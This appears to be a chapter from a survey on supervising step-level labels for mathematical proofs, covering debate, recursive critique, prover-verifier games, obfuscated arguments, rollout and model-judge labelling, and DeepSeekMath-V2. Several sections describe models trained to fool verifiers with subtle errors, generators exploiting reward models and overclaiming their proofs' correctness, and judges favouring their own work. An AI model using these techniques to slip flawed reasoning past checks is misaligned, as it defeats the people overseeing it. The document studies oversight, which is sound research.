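An annotator who cannot follow a step can ask a model to fill in the reasoning. The claim that $n^3 - n$ is always divisible by 6 becomes easy once a model expands it:

1. $n^3 - n = (n-1)\,n\,(n+1)$, a product of three consecutive integers.
2. At least one of the three is even, and exactly one is a multiple of 3.
3. The product is therefore divisible by both 2 and 3, and so by 6.

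If every small step is valid, the original claim is true. The generator may still have had no good reason for it, because the helper could have supplied the missing idea. A programme that rewards explicit justification should therefore label the original step "unjustified" and keep the expansion as evidence that the claim is true.

An error in the expansion is only weak evidence that the original step is wrong, because the helper may have argued badly for a true claim. The annotator should ask for another expansion or choose "cannot judge" rather than mark the original step invalid because of that error alone.

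Expanding a step also gives the annotator more chances to reject something valid, as a long solution does, so the expansion should stop as soon as she can judge each part.

### Two models arguing opposite sides

In a debate, one model argues that a step is valid, another argues that it is not, and the annotator decides which is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). The method is appealing because a model that defends a false claim faces an opponent that can win by exposing it.

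Earlier trials gave mixed results, and Jain and colleagues conclude from them that debate helps only when the debaters know something the judge does not. Many of those trials used questions about a story that only the debaters could read in full, so a debater could settle a point by quoting the text. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, note that reasoning problems are different because the gap there is in ability. An annotator can read the whole proof and still not understand it.

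Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared a simple debate with other kinds of help. They recruited raters online to judge whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model, were factually accurate. An AI assistant had searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and reached a verdict. Separate groups of raters saw different parts of this work, and one group saw two write-ups arguing for opposite verdicts. The main analysis covered the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident.

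Only the group that saw search results and quotations, without the assistant's reasoning or verdict, did significantly better than raters with no help. It was 73.3% accurate and also did significantly better than the debate group. Debate neither helped raters when the assistant's own verdict was right nor hurt them when it was wrong, so they may have ignored both sides. The debate was a single round with no rebuttals, on facts that raters could look up, so this result is weak evidence against longer debates about mathematics.

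The result suggests that when an annotator is stuck on a proof, a helper should show her the closest equivalent of a quotation. This would be something she can check for herself, such as the exact statement of a cited theorem with its conditions, a computed value or a proposed counterexample.

### Sending people only the doubtful cases

A programme can also let a model label the steps it is confident about and send the rest to people. Jain and colleagues ran their assistant 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted answers. They measured confidence as the share of the remaining answers that gave the most common verdict. Raters judged a sentence if that share was 62% or less.

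The assistant was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual raters. On the 280 doubtful sentences, however, a majority vote of the raters was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the assistant. Using the raters' verdicts on those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When raters could see the search results and quotations, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%.

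Practice may explain some of the second increase. Raters from earlier rounds could take part again, and in a later round, practised raters working without help brought the combined accuracy to 90.3%.

The method leaves the assistant's confident mistakes in place. The published figures imply that the assistant was wrong on about 236 sentences, and only about 111 of those were among the 280 that people saw. Even perfect raters would have left the other 125 uncorrected, for an overall accuracy of about 93.5%. In a labelling programme, the assistant might confidently reject valid steps that use an unfamiliar technique. People should also check a random sample of the steps on which the assistant is confident.

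### Critiques of critiques

If a critique is too hard to judge, it can itself be critiqued. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether each further level of critique is easier to judge than the one below. At the first level, a person compares two answers to a question, explains which seems right and gives their own answer. At the second level, another person also sees two of these critiques, and at the third level, a person also sees two critiques of critiques.

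The study began with 32 graduates who judged each other's work. On 64 multiple-choice questions from China's university entrance examination in mathematics, people answering alone were right 66.3% of the time. Accuracy rose to 82.5% at the first level of judging, 90.6% at the second and 93.8% at the third, while the time per judgment stayed at about 15 minutes.

A third-level verdict depends on six earlier pieces of work, so a fair comparison has to give other methods the same total effort. A majority vote among seven people answering alone reached 85.9%. A vote among second-level critiques reached 91.2%, and the third level beat that by less than two questions out of 64.

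Wen and colleagues then had people judge answers and critiques by two versions of the Qwen2.5 model, on harder mathematics questions and on an English test for university students. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test and model | Person alone | Model's first answers | First level | Second level | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 43.8 | 46.1 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
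| Mathematics, 72B | 43.8 | 63.3 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| English, 7B | 34.4 | 52.3 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| English, 72B | 34.4 | 65.6 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

At the first level, people who could not match the model on their own did better than its first answers in all four tests, which is encouraging for a labelling programme. Further levels were less reliable because accuracy fell at one level in each row, though only by a few questions.

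Wen and colleagues excluded from their test any questions that a model always answered correctly or always answered wrongly. An annotator most needs help with the questions the model always gets wrong, because every answer she sees may contain the same mistake. When they tested models as critics, Qwen2.5-14B found the right answer only 1.1% of the time if both answers it compared were wrong. People may do better, but the trial gives no figures for them.

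### Training generators to write checkable reasoning

Developers can also change what annotators have to read. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI showed why this may be necessary by training a model on grade-school mathematics and rewarding only correct final answers. Its solutions grew longer, worked each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right. Contractors given 45 seconds per solution judged them more slowly and less accurately than the model's original solutions.

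Their remedy is a prover-verifier game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. The verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct. The prover earns a reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions when it plays a helpful role and with incorrect ones when it plays a sneaky role. Training alternates between the two models for several rounds, so the verifier keeps learning from new attempts to fool it.

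The goal is to train the prover and verifier so that the verifier accepts all of the prover's correct solutions and rejects every incorrect solution. In practice the researchers could only approach this. The method worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. It became unstable with a much smaller verifier, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool.

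As training went on, contractors judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and many more of them were correct. This is good evidence that text a small model can check is also easier for hurried people to check, but it does not show that people could follow reasoning that needs mathematics they have never learned.

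The improvement came with lower accuracy, which the researchers call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the model trained to be checkable solved about 60% of the problems, while the one trained only for correctness solved 80%.

Kim and Lee try to make solutions checkable without losing accuracy by dividing the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other, the translator, rewrites the solution so that a verifier can check it. The translator must keep the solver's final answer, and it loses reward if it makes a wrong answer convincing. On a test of 1,024 grade-school problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%. A prover trained in a similar way to the earlier method scored 22.3%, but it had no room to reason before writing its proof, which may explain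 part of the gap. The experiment had no human judges, so it doesn't show whether people find the translated solutions easier to read.

Translation also makes it harder to label the solver's own steps. In Kim and Lee's experiment, a translation counts as faithful if it reaches the same final answer, even if its steps differ from the solver's. A label on a translated step is therefore evidence about the translation, and a developer who used it to reward the solver could be rewarding reasoning the solver never wrote.

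Both experiments also required problems with known answers. Developers can train a model on such problems and hope that it will also write clearly in proofs and in other fields, but neither experiment tested that.

### Errors that nobody can locate

Critiques, expansions and debates all depend on someone finding the faulty step. *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes arguments for which this may be impossible. A dishonest debater gives a long argument with an error somewhere in it. The honest debater may be sure the conclusion is false but unable to find the error, so the judge sees an argument that nobody has refuted.

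Suppose a debater claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime and supports this with a million smaller claims, each that the number has no factor in a particular range. If the number is the product of two large primes, one of the smaller claims is false. A quick computer test can show that the number is not prime without revealing its factors, so the honest debater knows that there is an error. But it would have to factor the number to find the false claim, which no known computer could do in a reasonable time.

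In this example the judge could run the quick test too. The problem is more serious when the honest debater has no such test to offer. Checking a random sample helps little, because a judge who examined 1,000 of the million claims would have only a 0.1% chance of including the false one. A step may therefore be wrong even if no critic has found a fault in it. If the annotator does not understand the step herself, the right label is still "cannot judge".

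One option is to require the generator to produce arguments that an annotator can check in full, and to give no credit for any others. This keeps the labels reliable but discards true results whose only known proofs are hard to check. Training the generator to write more legible arguments may reduce the number of such results, with some loss of accuracy.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras propose another method in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One model, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a smaller claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim until it reaches something a person can judge. The estimator only has to give probabilities that the prover cannot show to be wrong, so it no longer has to find the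 error.

In the example, an estimator that knew there was one false claim but not where it was could give each of the million claims a probability of 0.999999. If the prover does not know the location either, it has no good claim to challenge. Treating the claims as independent, the probability that all of them hold is

$$0.999999^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.37$$

so the argument gives the judge little reason to believe that the number is prime.

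The same calculation shows why the protocol works only for claims that have a "stable" argument, meaning one whose conclusion changes little when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. If all million claims were true, an estimator could still give each one 0.999999, and the difference from 1 would be too small for the prover to exploit. A correct argument would then fail as well. This main assumption is awkward for mathematics, where one false step can invalidate a proof, but it may better suit an empirical claim with several independent lines of evidence.

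The result is theoretical, and it assumes that training finds good strategies for both models and that people judge the smallest claims correctly. If annotators misjudged those claims, the human ceiling would return at the last stage.

It is unclear how often generators will produce obfuscated arguments without being trained to, but the sneaky prover shows that training can make them more likely to do so. Kirchner and colleagues found that its early solutions had several obvious mistakes, while later solutions had a single subtle mistake, and contractors caught fewer mistakes as training continued. The contractor test was a pilot with design flaws, and it used grade-school mathematics, where someone could still locate every error. Even so, training a generator against a critic similarly rewards mistakes that the critic misses.

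### Detecting over-reliance with planted errors

An annotator relies too much on an assistant when its wrong advice makes her less accurate than she would have been alone. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that an annotator who is "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant.

Jain and colleagues found that when their assistant was right, raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict were correct 86% of the time, compared with 71.3% for raters with no help. When the assistant was wrong, seeing the same material made raters significantly less accurate than having no help. Showing raters only the search results and quotations helped less when the assistant was right, raising accuracy to 79.3%, but did not reduce accuracy when it was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help).

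Whether a verdict is worth showing depends on how often the helper is right about the steps that people actually see. Suppose its verdict raises annotators' accuracy by 15 points when it is right and lowers it by 20 when it is wrong. If the helper is right with probability $h$, the average change is

$$15h - 20(1-h)$$

which is positive only if $h$ is above about 57%. At the assistant's overall accuracy of 87.7%, annotators would gain almost 11 points. At its 60.5% accuracy on the doubtful sentences, they would gain about 1. A programme that used the overall figure would expect far more benefit than it got.

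To measure over-reliance, a programme needs steps with known labels and some help that it knows to be wrong, either because it approves an invalid step or because it objects to a valid one. The programme then randomly assigns annotators to see no help, correct help or wrong help. The fall in accuracy from no help to wrong help measures over-reliance. The programme should report this fall separately for valid and invalid steps, because an annotator may be more likely to believe an invented error than false reassurance, or the reverse.

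Like other tests that use planted errors, this one should include some of the helper's real mistakes. A sneaky prover could supply more invalid steps, since its errors have already fooled one verifier. The test should run during annotators' ordinary work, after the programme has told them that some of the help will be wrong. It needs about 160 independent judgments in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 55%, and more if a few annotators provide most of the judgments.

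If the test shows over-reliance, the programme can hide the helper's verdict and show only material that the annotator can check. It can also ask for her own verdict first, which Jain and colleagues note has reduced over-reliance in earlier research. It should repeat the test as annotators gain experience. By Jain and colleagues' last round, unassisted raters' accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. On the doubtful sentences, search results and quotations no longer helped raters significantly, and the full write-up with its verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

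## Replacing annotators with rollouts and model judges

If annotators come to depend on a model's help, a developer may consider replacing them. Two methods are common. One is to continue the solution many times from each step and measure how often it reaches the known answer. The other is to have a language model judge whether the step is right. Both cost far less than human annotators, but each is limited by the ability of the model it uses.

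### Right answers with faulty steps

Checking only the final answer would take even less work, but it assumes that a solution with the right answer also has sound steps. ProcessBench shows that this assumption fails more often as problems get harder. Zheng and colleagues found faulty steps in 3.5% of right-answer solutions on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. Twelve open models from 2024 wrote the solutions, and none had a notably higher rate than the rest. The true rates may be higher, because the researchers discarded disputed solutions, which were probably more often flawed than sound.

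In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba (2025) found the same rise with difficulty in solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a model specialised in mathematics. Hard2Verify contains solutions by stronger models, but it offers no comparable figure because 78.5% of those solutions answer open-ended questions. In that dataset, more than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions had no incorrect step.

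### Labels from rollouts

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, label a step by what happens after it:

1. Take a problem with a known answer and a model's solution to it.
2. Cut the solution off just after the step in question.
3. Have a model, called the completer, write $N$ continuations from that point. These are the rollouts.
4. Count how many of them, $c$, reach the known answer.

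The hard estimate labels the step correct if any rollout succeeds, and the soft estimate is the share that succeed:

$$y_{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \ge 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } c = 0 \end{cases} \qquad\qquad y_{\text{soft}} = \frac{c}{N}$$

The researchers used eight rollouts per step to label about 440,000 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems, without labelling any steps by hand. They trained their PRM on the hard estimates because this required no change to the usual language model training. Reinforcement learning with this PRM raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small language model, on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, while using an outcome reward model raised it to 31.3%.

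The method takes a lot of compute. At eight continuations per step, a ten-step solution needs 80. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes how a later method, OmegaPRM, reduces this with a binary search for the first error. The search tests a step near the middle, then a later one if the rollouts succeed or an earlier one if they fail. About four tests, or 32 continuations, are enough for ten steps. The search assumes that rollouts succeed until the first error and fail from then on.

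That assumption fails when the completer is capable enough to correct an earlier mistake. *Athena* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two perfect squares differ by 133 and the task is to find their smallest possible sum. A partial solution wrongly factorised 133 as 13 × 10. A weak completer continued from there to a wrong answer, but a strong one found that the numbers would not be whole, tried 19 × 7 instead, and reached the correct answer of 205. Because the strong completer succeeded, the hard estimate would label the false factorisation correct.

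The opposite mistake occurs when a step is valid but the completer cannot finish the job. Suppose it succeeds only 5% of the time after a difficult valid step. All eight rollouts then fail with probability

$$0.95^8 \approx 0.66$$

so the step gets the wrong label 66% of the time. Now suppose that the completer recovers from a certain invalid step 20% of the time. At least one of eight rollouts succeeds with probability

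$$1 - 0.8^8 \approx 0.83$$

and the invalid step passes 83% of the time. Changing the rule only exchanges one mistake for the other:

| Rule for marking a step correct | Difficult valid step marked wrong | Recoverable invalid step marked correct |
|---|---|---|
| Any success in 8 rollouts | 66% | 83% |
| Any success in 32 rollouts | 19% | over 99% |
| At least two successes in 8 | 94% | 50% |

Soft estimates don't help, since they would average 0.05 for the valid step and 0.20 for the invalid one. The completer succeeds more often after the invalid step, so no score based on counting successes can rank the two correctly. A difficult valid step may be rejected by an annotator who cannot follow it, or labeled wrong by rollouts because the completer cannot finish from it. A PRM trained on either set of labels learns to score the step low.

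Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to rollouts estimating the chance of eventual success, while a PRM is supposed to judge whether the current step is correct. This difference also affects how a developer should combine the scores. A rollout estimate for one step already takes the later steps into account, so multiplying the estimates counts the same difficulty repeatedly. In their tests, PRMs trained on rollouts chose better solutions when only the last step's score was used, while those trained on human or model-judge labels did better with the product or minimum of the step scores.

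### Comparing human, rollout and model-judge labels

Zhang and colleagues compared the sources of labels by training the same 7-billion-parameter model three times, with labels from rollouts, a model judge (Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct) and humans. The rollout and judge labels covered the same 860,000 solutions, while the human labels came from about 264,000 PRM800K samples. The table gives each PRM's F1 score on ProcessBench, the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and on correct ones. On flawed solutions, the PRM must find the first error.

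| Source of labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Model judge | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Rollouts | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |

Rollout labels worked best on grade-school problems and worst on the harder sets. The PRM trained on rollout labels accepted 91.2% of the correct GSM8K solutions but only 41.3% of the correct OlympiadBench ones, as would be expected if it were biased against difficult valid steps. The PRM trained on human labels accepted 87.3% of the same OlympiadBench solutions.

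Training on rollout labels can also make a PRM too lenient. When the researchers trained a PRM on the Math-Shepherd labels, it passed 93.8% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions but found the error in only 7.4% of the flawed ones. These labels came from a different completer and different problems, so a developer cannot assume that rollouts are always too strict.

Human labels did best, although they were fewer and covered only MATH problems. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the annotators labelled different solutions than the rollouts and the judge did. The judge was also weak by later standards. It scored only 61.2 when tested directly on ProcessBench, while OpenAI's o1-mini, also from 2024, scored 87.9. A PRM trained on a judge's labels mostly inherits the judge's ability to find errors, so labels from a stronger judge might well have beaten PRM800K.

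The ranking reversed when Zhang and colleagues used each PRM to pick the best of eight solutions. The PRM trained on rollout labels averaged 65.9% correct answers, compared with 65.3% for judge labels and 64.9% for human labels. Majority voting beat all three at 66.2%. This is partly because the test rewards a PRM for choosing a right answer reached by faulty reasoning. Among such solutions to Omni-MATH problems, the PRM trained on human labels found the error in 28.2%, compared with 1.2% for the one trained on Math-Shepherd labels. A developer who compared the labels only by best-of-eight accuracy would have chosen the PRM that was worst at judging steps.

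### Keeping labels that agree

Since rollouts and judges make different mistakes, Zhang and colleagues combined them. In consensus filtering, they kept a solution only if both methods located the first error at the same step or both found none. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions remained. A PRM trained on these did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels, and much better than one trained on all the rollout labels. They trained their final PRMs on a larger pool, filtered from 3 million samples to 1.5 million. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 73.5 and the 72-billion-parameter model scored 78.3.

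The filter works well if the two methods fail on different steps. Rollouts mark the difficult valid step from earlier correct 34% of the time. If an independent judge accepts it 90% of the time, both methods will accept it 31% of the time and both will reject it 7% of the time. The step therefore stays in the data 37% of the time, and 82% of the surviving labels are right. But if the step is also unusual for the judge, and the judge accepts it only 40% of the time, just 26% of the surviving labels are right, even though both methods agree on them.

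Even in the favourable case, the filter removes most of the difficult valid steps and keeps nearly all the easy ones. The method in *Athena* has the same weakness. Wang and colleagues label each step with both a weak and a strong completer, and keep the label only if the two agree. In a test on 50 problems from PRM800K, the weak completer's labels were 78.2% accurate and the strong one's 83.4%, while labels on which they agreed were 94.1% accurate. But the method drops every step where the strong completer succeeds and the weak one fails, and these will include many valid steps that are hard to build on. The test took PRM800K's human labels as the truth, so it could not show whether the filtered labels were better than the annotators' own.

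### Correcting the rollouts

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, tried to correct rollout labels instead of discarding them. A model judge checks each successful rollout for a later step that explicitly revises or rejects the step being tested. If there is one, the rollout counts as a failure. In the example with two squares, the strong completer abandoned 13 × 10, so its success would no longer count in favour of that factorisation.

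Xie and colleagues then trained a PRM on the corrected labels. Wherever its prediction differed from a label by more than a set amount, they replaced the label with the prediction, and they repeated this over several rounds. The PRM scored an average of 30.4 on ProcessBench with the original labels, 44.3 after the judge's corrections and 57.4 after the repeated training. *SCAN* (2025) had also treated rollout labels as noisy data to learn from.

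Nearly all of the gain on hard problems came from catching more errors. On OlympiadBench, the PRM found the error in 35.8% of flawed solutions, up from 12.6%, but the share of correct solutions it accepted rose only from 60.1% to 60.5%. This is unsurprising because a rollout that corrects an earlier mistake contains evidence of that mistake in its text, while one that fails after a valid step contains no sign that the step was valid.

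The repeated training could in principle correct such labels, but only where the PRM's predictions differ from them. If rollouts consistently mislabel a certain technique as wrong, the PRM will learn the same error and the labels will stay uncorrected.

### Why DeepSeek abandoned process reward models

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model, explains why the company gave up on PRMs after trying them. Its researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to decide whether a given step was correct. They thought automatic labels might not be good enough and human labelling would not scale. They also expected the generator to exploit any PRM, which they would then have to retrain using extra resources. They still found PRMs useful for ranking solutions and guiding a search, but judged the benefit too small for large-scale reinforcement learning.

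Of these reasons, only the difficulty of labelling steps directly concerns the human ceiling, since the others would remain even if annotators were perfect. DeepSeek could also do without step labels because much of R1's training used problems with answers that a program could check. For proofs, which have no such answers, the company published a system in November 2025 that relies on a model as the judge.

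### What model judges miss

A model judge evaluates the reasoning itself, so it can mark a bad step as wrong even if it led to a right answer. This is also useful outside mathematics. In *PRO-Step*, Kim, Lee and Kim (2026) study systems that search documents before answering a question, where a poor search can still end in the right answer. They used QwQ-32B to label every step of 31,728 attempts for both its logic and its support in the documents. They kept the steps after an error because the system could recover with a better search. The resulting PRM raised the average share of exactly correct answers across five tests from 32.7% to 34.5%. This gain is modest and does not directly measure the accuracy of the labels.

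Hard2Verify does test judges directly, on competition mathematics. Pandit and colleagues report the average of a judge's accuracy on correct steps and on incorrect steps (balanced accuracy), and the harmonic mean of those two accuracies. These figures are enough to calculate both error rates. The first two columns below come from that calculation, and the last gives the F1 score for finding the first error.

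| Judge | Correct steps accepted | Incorrect steps caught | Balanced accuracy | First-error F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% | 86.5% | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% | 83.4% | 52.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 44% | 70.6% | 39.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% | 56.2% | 21.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 10% | 54.3% | 2.5 |

The weaker judges accepted almost every step. Judges that were better at solving hard problems generally ranked higher, so Pandit and colleagues suggest that a judge may need some of that ability to find errors.

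One judge, Seed-OSS-36B, accepted a step in which Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed a general identity between polynomials after proving it for a single value. The judge did not mention this gap, but a human annotator pointed out that polynomials can be equal at one point without having the same coefficients.

Results on older benchmarks can overstate how good a PRM is. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the larger of the PRMs that Zhang and colleagues built with consensus filtering, scored 78.3 for finding the first error on ProcessBench but only 37.3 on Hard2Verify, where GPT-5 scored 69.7. Its balanced accuracy on individual Hard2Verify steps was 55.8%, little better than guessing. Hard2Verify has harder problems, and its solutions come from stronger models. ProcessBench's solutions all came from Qwen and Llama models, so the PRM may also have been better suited to their style.

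Giving a judge longer to think helped more than asking it repeatedly. With more reasoning, gpt-oss-20B's harmonic mean on individual steps rose from 59.7 to 70.9. Majority votes over as many as 16 quick judgments barely improved on a single one, which suggests the quick judgments tended to miss the same errors.

These judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models would probably do better. The available results for 2026 judges concern whole proofs. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, judges decided whether an olympiad proof should pass, given a reference solution. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the human grader on 85.5% of 200 proofs and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 84.0%. The much cheaper GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 87.5%, but this lead is too small to show that it was better. A judge that failed every proof would have agreed on 71.5%.

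Three cheap model judges made fewer false accepts when all three had to pass a proof than when a majority was enough. On the full set of 1,000 proofs, the human grader had also passed 85.5% of the proofs accepted unanimously, compared with 74.4% of those accepted by majority vote. But the unanimous rule accepted only 77.7% of the proofs the human had passed, while the majority rule accepted 91.2%.

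All these judges had a reference solution, which makes the task easier than labelling steps in a new proof. Leniency was still a problem for a strong model in 2026. When Claude Opus 5 graded research-level proofs in the Ramanujan Challenge without AI reports to help it, 23.4% of its verdicts were false accepts.

### How a well-equipped grader fails

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* describes ProofGrader, a model judge with almost every aid. It runs OpenAI's o3 five times on each proof, with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and takes the median score. On a scale from 0 to 7, its scores differed from the experts' by an average of 0.93 points.

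The researchers also used it to pick the best of 16 proofs for each of 29 problems. Human graders gave its choices an average of 4.14 points, compared with 4.62 for the best possible choices. They gave an average of 2.48 to the choices of a simpler judge, which could only label proofs "correct" or "incorrect" and so could not distinguish a barely adequate proof from an excellent one.

The researchers found that when ProofGrader made larger mistakes, it gave too much credit about as often as too little. It sometimes treated a fatal logical error as a small gap in the justification, or gave marks for a sophisticated framework whose central claim was false. In other cases it deducted marks twice for one flaw, penalized an early slip in an otherwise correct proof, or required a reason for every tiny inference. Annotators make similar mistakes when a step looks impressive or leaves out more than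 they expect.

The grader's accuracy also fell when the researchers replaced the marking scheme used by the human graders with a newly generated one, even if the same model had written both. Part of the grader's measured agreement with them may therefore come from shared instructions rather than an independent understanding of the proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the schemes, and experts considered about 85% of them reasonable. Open problems have no reference solution from which to write a scheme.

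### A verifier that answers to another verifier

DeepSeek's system tries to do without reference solutions. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier to read a proof, list its problems and give it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The score covers the whole proof, which avoids having to define a step. To train the verifier, mathematical experts scored a sample of model-written proofs, and the verifier earned more reward the closer its score $s'$ came to the expert's score $s$:

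$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

Under this reward, if an expert gives a proof 0, the verifier can earn full marks by also giving 0, even if it invents the error. The researchers therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the problems in the verifier's report exist and justify the score. Experts again supplied the training labels, this time by scoring the verifier's reports. The verifier's reward then became the product of its scores for format, accuracy and report quality. The average quality of the reports, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the verifier's proof scores.

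The generator also has to judge its own proof. When the researchers simply asked it to write a proof and assess it, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. So they based 76% of the reward on the verifier's score for the proof and 24% on how accurate and well supported the generator's self-assessment was. A proof that the verifier scores 0 gets a reward of 0 if the generator presents it as perfect, but 0.24 if the generator reports its flaws accurately. A correct proof that the generator recognises as correct gets a reward of 1.

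As the generator improved, experts needed longer to label its proofs, so the researchers automated the labelling too. The verifier analyses each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks every report of a problem. If enough of the reports with the lowest score hold up, the proof gets that score. If no report holds up, the proof gets a 1. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and the researchers report that its labels matched expert judgment well in quality checks.

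Human judgment had already shaped the scoring rules and the experts' scores for early proofs and for the verifier's reports. It was used again in the quality checks and the final evaluation. Checking a reported error is easier than finding one, so experts can supervise harder proofs this way than they could grade unaided. But the meta-verifier checks only the problems that the verifier reports, so a flawed proof is labelled correct if the verifier finds nothing wrong with it.

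Repeated analysis helps catch flaws that the verifier only sometimes notices. If each analysis has an independent 5% chance of finding a flaw, 64 analyses will find it at least once about 96% of the time. If the chance is zero because the verifier does not understand the flaw, more analyses will not find it. The generator would then receive the full reward for a false proof that it confidently calls correct.

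The final tests suggest that such flaws were not common in competition mathematics. DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. Experts graded the proofs. According to Shao and colleagues, the proofs for the fully solved problems passed all 64 verification attempts, and the generator usually identified the real flaws in the others. This is good evidence, but from a small number of problems that people had already solved.

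### Do judges share the generator's blind spots?

DeepSeekMath-V2 is especially open to the objection that a judge trained like the generator will overlook the same errors. Each new generator starts as a copy of the verifier, and from the second round each new verifier starts from a model that can both write and check proofs. If that model has learned a false version of a theorem, the generator may use it in a proof and the verifier may accept the proof.

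In Hard2Verify, three models judged both their own solutions and each other's, so the results can test the objection. The table gives the percentage of incorrect steps each judge caught.

| Judge | In Claude Sonnet 4's solutions | In Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions | In GPT-5's solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.8 | 24.9 | 25.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.5 | 74.6 | 78.4 |
| GPT-5 | 80.5 | 74.0 | 79.4 |

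The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude give no sign that a model is especially bad at catching its own mistakes. Gemini caught the fewest errors in its own solutions, but GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, by a similar margin, so Gemini's errors were probably just harder to find. Claude caught its own errors far more often than those of the two stronger models.

Gemini and GPT-5 both rejected correct steps more often in each other's solutions than in their own. Gemini rejected about 7% of the correct steps in its own solutions and 15% in GPT-5's, while GPT-5 rejected about 4% in its own and 8% in Gemini's. A judge from another model family may therefore bring back the bias against unfamiliar reasoning that developers hoped to avoid by replacing annotators.

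The study behind ProofGrader gives more support to the objection. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each graded both models' proofs using the same reference solutions and marking schemes. On average, Gemini scored its own proofs 1.42 points higher than the experts did, while R1 scored them 0.96 points higher. R1 scored its own proofs 0.99 points higher than the experts did, while Gemini scored them 0.45 points higher. Each judge thus scored its own proofs about half a point higher than the other judge did. OpenAI's o3 scored its own proofs 0.37 points lower than the experts did, so this bias is not universal.

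These averages do not show whether two judges miss the same errors. A programme can test this by giving both judges steps with known errors and counting how many errors both miss. If each judge misses 20% of the errors and their misses are independent, about 4% will be missed by both. If they instead miss the same 15%, the second judge catches only a quarter of the errors the first misses, and a third model with similar training may add even less.

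## Formal proof checking and the AI-written proofs of 2026

Two model judges may miss the same error because they were trained on similar material. Lean, a language for writing mathematics as computer code, avoids this problem because its checker applies fixed rules of inference. In 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of research-level proofs, many with Lean versions. Mathematicians' attempts to review them show how much human judgment a formal check can replace.

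### What Lean checks

To use Lean, someone states a theorem precisely and writes out an argument for it. The software then confirms that each inference follows from the axioms, the definitions and results already proved. This example proves that the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1:

```lean
theorem p_nonneg (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) :
    0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
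  have h : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [h]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg (x - 1)) (by linarith)
```

The first two lines state the theorem. The line beginning with "have" states that the polynomial equals (x − 1)²(x + 1), and "ring" makes Lean check this by algebra. The last two lines substitute the factors and show that neither can be negative. If the "have" line had mistakenly given (x − 1)(x + 1)², Lean would have reported an error there.

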